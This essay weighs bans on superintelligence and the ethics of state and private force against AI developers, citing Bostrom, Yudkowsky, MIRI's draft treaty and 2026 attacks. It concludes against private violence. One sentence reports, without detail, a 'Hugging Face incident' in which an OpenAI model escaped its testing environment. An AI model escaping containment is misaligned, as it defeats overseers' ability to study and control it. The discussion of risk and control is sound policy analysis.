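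Some Americans want a legal right to own and use computers. In April 2025, Montana's governor signed the state legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), the government may restrict the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. The code's *Definitions* (2025) defines this as an interest of the highest order that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Its *Legislative findings* (2025) base the right on the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression.

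The act would protect Marta's laptop well but would do less for a company training a superintelligence, because preventing everyone's death is as compelling an interest as a government can have. The dispute would be over whether a narrower measure could achieve it. The act also protects only lawful purposes, and a valid federal ban would override it. Its sponsors also considered danger, since the bill's title includes "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

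The most serious argument against a ban is that some people would die or stay poor while they waited for AI. Bostrom cites a rate of 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, about as many as died in the Second World War by some estimates. About 800 million people live on less than $3 a day, according to the World Bank. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and make most goods cheap, a ban would be a tyranny of the majority too, because a healthy and comfortable majority would be protecting itself at the expense of the dying and the poor.

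Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner. Yet in the AI Policy Institute's survey, the oldest voters were the most worried about AI. Bostrom accepts that what people say they want may differ from what would benefit them personally. Older people may think AI is riskier than he does, or they may care more about their grandchildren than about their own chance of a longer life.

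The figure of 62 million is an upper limit on the deaths a year's delay would cause, because it is based on the assumption that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths at once. A ban that spared existing systems would cause fewer deaths, since doctors could keep using them. Sixty-two million people are about 0.8% of everyone alive, so a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points.

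### How long to wait

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence turns this comparison into a model. It keeps the life expectancies of his simplest version, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, but assumes that safety research reduces the chance of disaster by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch is when waiting another year would lose as many expected years of life as it saved.

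Suppose the risk is now 20% and research reduces it by a tenth each year. A year's delay would lower it to 18%, sparing 2% of people on average. In the model, 2.5% of people die of other causes during that year. A fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so about 2% of people die because of the delay. Gains and losses are almost equal from the start, and the best delay is only about eight months.

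Bostrom then varies the assumptions. With the same rate of safety progress, his tables give these delays:

| Assumptions | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years count for less, by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| The same, but life after superintelligence is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
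| The same, but each extra year matters less the longer a life already is | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have a finished system to study. He advises moving quickly to that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before putting the system to use. If he is right, a ban on development now would come at the wrong time. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, also found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but worried that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even more risk.

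### What the model leaves out

In this model, launching at the best time can still carry a high risk of killing everyone. In the first row of the table, the launch happens when that risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 50%.

The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but the actual rate is about 0.8% because most people alive are young or middle-aged. Correcting only this, with the rate rising slowly as today's population ages, makes the best delay in the 20% example about ten years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch about 7% instead of 19%.

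Counting future generations would further strengthen the case for delay. Bostrom leaves them out here, but notes that his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced the risk of extinction. Ordinary medicine could also strengthen the case. If people became confident that new treatments would slow ageing by 90% within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most people would live to see the launch. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

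His advice to build quickly and pause late also works only if developers can keep a finished system under control while they study it. The Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its testing environment, is a reason to doubt that they can.

A commenter on LessWrong also complained that Bostrom's paper states its conclusions flatly although they depend on unusual assumptions. One version of the paper calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon, while another calls it only "plausible". Häggström, who at 58 has less time to wait than younger people, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent". Bostrom says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. It does show that a ban has a downside, which grows the longer the ban lasts.

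### What a vote adds

When an activity is dangerous, somebody has to decide how much danger to accept, and a majority has a better claim to do this than a company does. But a majority's dislike of an activity doesn't make it dangerous. If 90% of a country voted to ban image generators because they found the pictures ugly, the reason would be no better than if one person had given it.

Mill expected majorities to be right more often about conduct that affects them than about other people's private lives, because in the first case they judge only their own interests. Superintelligence would affect everyone, but voters have no experience of it. Experts can estimate the risk, if only roughly, but their expertise doesn't extend to how much risk a nation should accept in exchange for better medicine. Voters could therefore set the limit on risk, directly or through a legislature, and an independent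 body could judge whether a project exceeded it.

The majority is still entitled to decide when the risk is uncertain. Legislatures often restrict chemicals before anyone knows exactly how harmful they are. Voters can repeal a mistaken ban on superintelligence, though too late for people who died in the meantime, whereas mistakenly allowing it might kill everyone who could reverse the decision.

A majority has less authority over foreigners. Mill disapproved of Mormon polygamy in Utah but denied that any community has a right to force another to be civilised, provided the other community commits no aggression and lets unhappy members leave. So Americans may not deprive Indonesian hospitals of AI just because most Americans distrust it. But a country that trained a superintelligence would endanger people abroad, so an American vote to build one would have no more authority over Indonesians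 than a vote to ban it.

Future people can't vote on whether to build superintelligence. If present voters forbid it, later generations may be poorer and die younger than they could have, but they can change the law. If superintelligence is built and causes extinction, there will be no later generations. Philosophers disagree about whether never bringing people into existence wrongs them, so the loss of future generations is a weaker argument for a ban than the danger to people already alive.

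### Bans that end and bans that do not

A temporary ban needs less justification than a permanent one because it takes less from people who want AI. Someone who uses a chatbot might lose nothing during a two-year halt to training more powerful systems, because they could keep using it. But a dying patient could lose their life if the halt delayed a treatment that those systems would have helped find.

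Supporters of a permanent ban have to defend it against any later evidence, including proof that engineers can control a superintelligence. Pointing to the danger is not enough, because the harm principle supports coercion only while the danger lasts. They would have to show that control is impossible, which would be very hard, or argue that superintelligence is wrong even if it is safe, which is not a ground for coercion.

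Temporary bans may also last longer than voters intended. Bostrom suggests that decision-makers may keep postponing a launch, like a swimmer who puts off getting into cold water, or that they may always be too young and healthy to benefit much from an early one. The same problem arises when nobody has the job of judging whether a condition for lifting the ban has been met, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions of this kind.

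A legislature could reduce this danger by giving the ban an expiry date, so that opponents of AI had to win support for it again every few years. A deadlocked legislature might then let the ban lapse even though the danger that justified it remained. Requiring a vote on renewal, and keeping the ban in force until that vote, would avoid this, but it would give opponents of AI a reason to delay the vote.

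### Force between states

Supporters of a ban also have to justify what they would do to people who break it. Under two standard tests in the ethics of force, enforcement must be necessary, meaning that no less harmful measure would work, and proportionate, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents.

The Sanders and Casar bill's maximum sentence of 20 years in prison might be proportionate for an executive who knowingly trained a superintelligence in secret, but it would be excessive for a programmer who modified an ordinary model and then discovered that it met the bill's broad definition. Prison is also of little use against a foreign government.

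In March 2023, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too weak. His article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every advanced chip sold and lower the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. They would be willing to destroy a data centre by airstrike if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, and to accept some risk of nuclear war. He proposed these actions for states, not for private people.

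An airstrike on a data centre could be proportionate if Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but that depends on the risks of extinction and nuclear war. Suppose a strike had a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people, which is 10 million deaths on average. If the data centre had a 1% chance of causing human extinction and the strike would remove that risk, the strike would save 80 million lives on average. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 10,000, it would save only 800,000. The government ordering the strike would have to estimate both risks, probably from secret intelligence about a project it feared.

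Necessity is also hard to establish. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor that it believed would produce material for weapons. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, and some historians think it led Iraq to begin a larger, secret programme. An attack on a data centre could have the same effect, because the builders could move to smaller, hidden sites. Countries that had refused the treaty would also have strong grounds to object to an attack, since the UN Charter generally allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval.

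Later proposals set out more steps before force. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would do the following:

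- move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, into monitored sites
- forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used for GPT-4, and monitor smaller ones down to 10^22
- ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the limits harder to verify

The draft allows sabotage, seizure and military attacks on hardware to be used against violators, including countries that have not signed. These measures must be necessary and proportionate, and are a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council.

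The draft does better than the 2023 article on both tests. Sixteen such chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, so inspectors would have no reason to visit Marta. A hospital could keep its diagnostic system and probably train a new one, because systems that read scans need far less computation than large language models. Most of the burden would fall on large AI companies and their investors. However, the ban on research would reach people who had done nothing more than have an idea, and the draft would still let one state attack another over what the other might build.

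Bostrom lists other ways enforcement could go wrong. An exemption for national security would push AI into the armed forces, where there is less public scrutiny. Signatories might cheat or accuse each other of cheating, and the power needed to police a worldwide ban could become a step towards a totalitarian world government. He considers a pause by the leading company less risky in these respects, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause would not protect anyone for long if competitors were only a few months behind.

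### When the danger fits on a desk

A ban on companies may eventually have to extend to individuals. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for eight years, a training run of 10^24 operations would shrink by a factor of about 4,000, and a single H100 could finish it in about a week. Gains may be smaller for small systems, but governments would eventually have to lower the limit on training computation, as Yudkowsky proposed. They would then have to inspect private computers or suppress the research that makes those computers more dangerous.

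Bostrom considered the general problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that continued progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless humanity greatly improves its ability to police individuals and govern the world. His main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from everyday materials, so even one murderous person in a million would be enough to destroy many cities.

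Bostrom illustrated what prevention might then require with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings for signs of forbidden activity, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He did not recommend building this now, and he warned that such powers could support a lasting tyranny.

Surveillance on this scale would pass the necessity test only if small groups could cause a global catastrophe and narrower measures, such as controls on chips or dangerous materials, had failed. Neither condition is met for superintelligence while training it takes a large data centre. Even if both were, proportionality would be hard to satisfy. If eight billion people wore tags and the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would investigate 8,000 innocent people a day, or almost three million a year. Everyone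 else would lose their privacy too, including people like Ruth, who has never used AI.

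## May a minority stop AI by force?

Even if AI is as dangerous as its harshest critics believe, private violence against AI developers fails the usual moral tests for defending other people, mainly because violence would not stop AI. Peaceful law-breaking is easier to justify. The main protest groups reject violence, but in 2026 attackers targeted an AI executive's home and a research institute's offices, and threats against AI companies increased.

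### From marching to violence

Opponents who want to do more than vote can protest lawfully, commit civil disobedience, destroy property or attack people. A lawful march needs no special justification in a democracy, because the marchers try to change people's minds and leave them free to ignore the march. PauseAI asks its protesters to pledge nonviolence, and its *Protesters Code of Conduct* describes violence as "the quickest way to undermine our message".

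John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change a law or policy. People who commit it usually accept their punishment. Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025 largely fits this description. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, the protesters refused a police offer to let them continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away. A jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business and two other offences. She was willing to go to jail if it helped spread the group's warnings, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

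Rawls thought civil disobedience was justified only against clear and serious injustice, normally after ordinary political appeals had failed. Stop AI could say that risking everyone's life without asking them is such an injustice. But people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and opponents had barely begun to make ordinary appeals at the time of the blockade. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill only 19 months later. Blocking a door briefly does little harm, though, so it needs much less justification than violence.

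Saboteurs usually work in secret and try to avoid punishment, so most sabotage is not civil disobedience in Rawls's sense. Damaging a machine is less serious than injuring a person, but it is hard to damage machines without putting people at risk. A fire can kill a night guard, and a hospital may depend on the computers in a data centre.

### Attacks and threats in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone associated with Stop AI. According to the forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, PauseAI US responded that it was completely separate from Stop AI and that its volunteers must sign a commitment to nonviolence. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Stop AI disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of its leaders. In an earlier dispute between the two, he had reportedly suggested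 abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI said it had removed him in 2025 and had always kept to nonviolent activism.

The most serious attack came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas attacked Sam Altman's home and then OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, *Wall Street Journal*, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty and that police found a manifesto that advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors.

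Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring the violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had no role in the group, had attended none of its events, and had posted 34 messages on its public forum in about two years, none explicitly calling for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

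The suspect therefore had little contact with either group, though he may still have been influenced by extinction warnings he read elsewhere. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) partly blame AI enthusiasts, because describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate.

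Ellis and colleagues also found that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) described what appears to be one company's response to such threats. Such monitoring might help prevent attacks, but it could also discourage peaceful critics.

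The same month, vandals damaged an AI laboratory and left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres, as Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*. Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *В Монреале разгромили офисы двух ИИ-компаний*, on the Russian technology site iXBT, that the attack hit two offices in Montreal, including one belonging to the research institute Mila. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, wants to ban the most dangerous AI himself and is one of the best-known scientists to have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

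Data centres have drawn hostility too. Wilkins reported in July that members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion targeted a future Microsoft data centre. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings. The arrests alone are not evidence of violence, since police can arrest someone just for refusing to leave.

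### The argument from defence of others

Most people think it is permissible to use force to protect an innocent person from an attacker. Someone who believes superintelligence would kill everyone might apply the same reasoning to the companies trying to build it:

1. The companies pose a grave and unjust threat to innocent people.
2. The threat is imminent.
3. Force is necessary to avert the threat.
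4. Force is proportionate to the harm it prevents.
5. Force has a reasonable chance of success.
6. The people it would harm are liable to it, meaning that their own conduct has cost them their usual right not to be harmed.
7. Therefore, force is permissible.

Experts' estimates of the risk AI poses to everyone's life range from very small to very large. Self-defence always comes before the harm it is meant to prevent, yet *Self-Defense* (Alexander, 2011) points out that philosophers have written little about how probable that harm must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a homeowner who hears that a murderer has escaped and then aims a shotgun at the murderer's innocent twin, who has only come to use the phone. Her mistake is understandable, but on several accounts she now poses an unjust threat that others may stop. Someone who attacked an engineer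 over an AI system that would have been harmless would be in her position, with far weaker evidence.

Defensive violence must be necessary, and opponents of AI still have lawful ways to try to stop it. They can campaign for a ban, support a treaty, go on strike or persuade engineers to resign. They may reply that these are unlikely to work in time, and that defenders need not choose a gentler method that will probably fail. For example, killing an attacker may count as necessary if it has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has a 10% chance, but probably not if breaking his arm has a 70% chance. This reasoning supports violence against AI only if violence is much more likely to succeed than the lawful methods, and there is little reason to think it is.

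Eliezer Yudkowsky wants states to be ready to enforce a moratorium by airstrike, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he rejects private violence and argues that it would not stop AI. In his view, if the head of a laboratory tried to close it, someone else would get the job, and researchers from a ruined company would join its rivals. If one researcher died before making a discovery, another would make a similar one a few months later. He concludes that stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because it would only delay the disaster slightly.

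Violence could also make a ban less likely. *You can't trust violence*, by an AI safety advocate, predicts that attacks would discredit the movement and give governments an excuse to suppress dissent. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* adds that governments might treat AI safety as a security threat and make decisions in secret, which would make international agreement harder. These predictions are plausible. After the April attack, some people were quick to blame the whole movement for one man's alleged crime.

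Many people whom an attack might harm bear little or no responsibility for the danger. Cleaners, security guards and executives' children do not build AI. But people who contribute only a little to a threat are not always exempt from defensive force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which 110 people each pour a litre of water into a bath so that a murderer can drown someone. Although no single litre makes a difference, it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of the helpers if that is the only way to escape. However, the helpers know they are taking part in a murder, whereas most AI engineers believe their work is harmless or beneficial, and some took their jobs to make AI safer.

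Senior people at AI companies have more responsibility, but that does not make them legitimate targets. On several accounts of liability, people lose their right not to be harmed only if harming them would avert the threat. On those accounts, if killing an executive would not stop superintelligence, the executive keeps the right not to be killed, however reckless the company has been.

Some philosophers allow futile defence. They think a man surrounded by killers may shoot one of them even though he will die anyway, perhaps to defend his honour or to protest against the wrong. His situation is very different from that of AI's opponents, because his attackers are certainly trying to kill him and he has nothing else to try.

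**Proportionality.** If the other premises were true, preventing extinction could justify a great deal of harm. But the person using force would also need to consider whether the people being defended want to be defended this way. Marta, the translator who would vote to outlaw superintelligence, might be horrified if someone killed an engineer on her behalf. On one view, a defender who would also harm bystanders may not count the benefit to people who have refused to be defended, so someone who bombed an office to save humanity could not cite all eight billion lives as justification.

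### When waiting may be too late

Opponents have most reason to reject the premise that a threat must be imminent before force is justified. Suppose a kidnapper plans to kill his prisoner next Friday, and her only chance to escape is today. Few people would tell her to wait until Friday. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that the law should drop the imminence requirement because it can forbid the only force that would work. Similarly, a superintelligent system might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it, so people who waited for certainty could lose their only chance to act.

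This is a good objection to requiring imminence, but it doesn't affect the other premises. The prisoner knows what her kidnapper intends, and force would free her, but an attack on one company would leave the others at work. If waiting is dangerous, that is also a reason to pass a law before the evidence is complete, and a law can bind every company at once.

A bolder version of the reply relies on the size of the danger. In the forum thread *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo*, one commenter argued that anyone certain of doom should try anything with a chance of success, however small. Critics use the same reasoning to accuse AI safety campaigners of inconsistency. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology* asks why people who believe in an existential threat only write opinion pieces and give speeches.

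Yudkowsky answers that killing puppies would not cure a child's terminal cancer, even if the parent were certain of the diagnosis. Likewise, being certain of a danger does not make an attack effective against it. A tiny chance of success is not enough either, because an attack might also make things worse. If it were equally likely to raise or lower the risk of extinction by the same amount, its average benefit would be zero, however many lives were at stake. Someone who is sure of doom may also be wrong, and killing people cannot be undone.

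### The unilateralist's curse

Lone attackers have another reason to distrust their own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied cases in which many people can each act alone for what they believe is the common good. They found that such people act too often, because one person who overestimates the benefits is enough for the action to happen. They called this the **unilateralist's curse**.

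Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and each of *N* people has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If they judge independently and act on their conclusions, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 5%, the chance rises quickly with the number of people:

| People able to act | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
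| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

If 20 people judge independently and each is right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The harm comes from letting the most optimistic person decide for everyone, even when nobody is selfish or unusually careless. In 1859, for instance, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm. Rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

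The unilateralist's curse is a reason not to commit sabotage alone, because the more people who could each act, the more likely it is that at least one will do so by mistake. If 10,000 people were frightened enough of AI to consider violence, and each independently had a 1-in-10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that it would help, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them would reach that conclusion. Someone who finds the case for an attack convincing should therefore ask why thousands of others with the same fears have rejected it.

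The argument against acting alone applies equally to a developer. If ten companies could each launch an unsafe superintelligence, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would launch it would be about 65%. A company that is confident when its rivals are worried may have found a better safety method, or it may be the one that has made the mistake.

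These figures hold only if the judgements are independent. If all ten companies relied on the same faulty safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of a launch would be closer to 10%. People who conclude that violence would help may still decide against it for moral reasons or out of fear of prison, which lowers the chance of sabotage.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or defer to the law or a majority vote. In one version of their model, each of four people should act only if the benefit looks at least as large as the typical error in their estimates.

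It is less clear who should vote. A vote among AI companies would leave out almost everyone their decision affects. It would also be biased towards building, because people who thought superintelligence too dangerous would never have learned to build it. A vote on sabotage would have the same problem if only people willing to commit it could vote.

One objection to the rule that Bostrom and colleagues propose is that following it might not have led to better outcomes in the past. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that they concede this is unclear. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War in 1971, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than their failures, and that the wider public might have voted for the leak.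 Ellsberg's leak also differs from violence such as destroying a laboratory, because it gave the public information with which to decide for itself instead of trying to take the decision away from it.

### Do radical tactics win support?

People usually like a group less when it uses radical tactics. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments in which participants read about protests by various movements, including campaigns for animal rights and against abortion. Participants gave less support to movements that blocked highways or vandalised property. They thought these actions immoral and felt less connected to the movement, so they identified with it less.

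The effect on other groups in the same movement can be positive. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants. The first was about animal rights, and had three stages:

1. Participants read about one group, which had either a moderate aim (better conditions on farms) or a radical one (an end to all use of animals).
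2. They also read that it used either peaceful demonstrations or radical tactics, which included blocking offices and in some cases advocating violence against farmers.
3. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 when the other group was peaceful and 5.25 when it used radical tactics. In the second experiment, about climate change, support rose from 69 to 73 on a different scale. The moderate group seemed more reasonable compared with a radical one.

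The group that used the radical tactics lost much more support than the moderate group gained. In the first experiment, its support fell from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the moderate group's gain. A radical aim lowered support even more, from 4.46 to 2.53, without clearly helping the moderate group. If the same is true of AI protest, Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban may reduce its support more than its blockades do.

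Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a positive result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. Outside the experiment, an AI company could tell the public that PauseAI and violent extremists are the same movement. According to Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen found in a review that radical groups can help or harm moderate ones, and they warned of a negative effect when violence is involved.

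Disruption can also draw attention to a cause. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes research in which extreme protests reduced support for the activists but increased concern about the climate. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt showed British adults news articles about disruptive protests, drawn at random from two years of coverage. In the preliminary results, the effects on environmental attitudes were mostly positive.

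These studies are better evidence about blockades than about attacks on people, because most of the protests in them were disruptive rather than deadly. An attempted murder would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. The participants were also judging familiar causes, while many people don't yet have a view of campaigns to stop AI. The first thing they hear about such a campaign could shape their opinion of it for a long time.

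Polls about political violence can greatly exaggerate support for it. In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Sean Westwood and colleagues found that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates. The median estimate of support for partisan violence was 18.5% in previous surveys but 2.9% in theirs. Nearly all their respondents wanted prosecutors to charge people who committed such acts. A poll on violence over AI could mislead in the same way unless it excluded inattentive respondents and described specific acts, because someone who says that "force" against AI companies is justified may be thinking of a court order.
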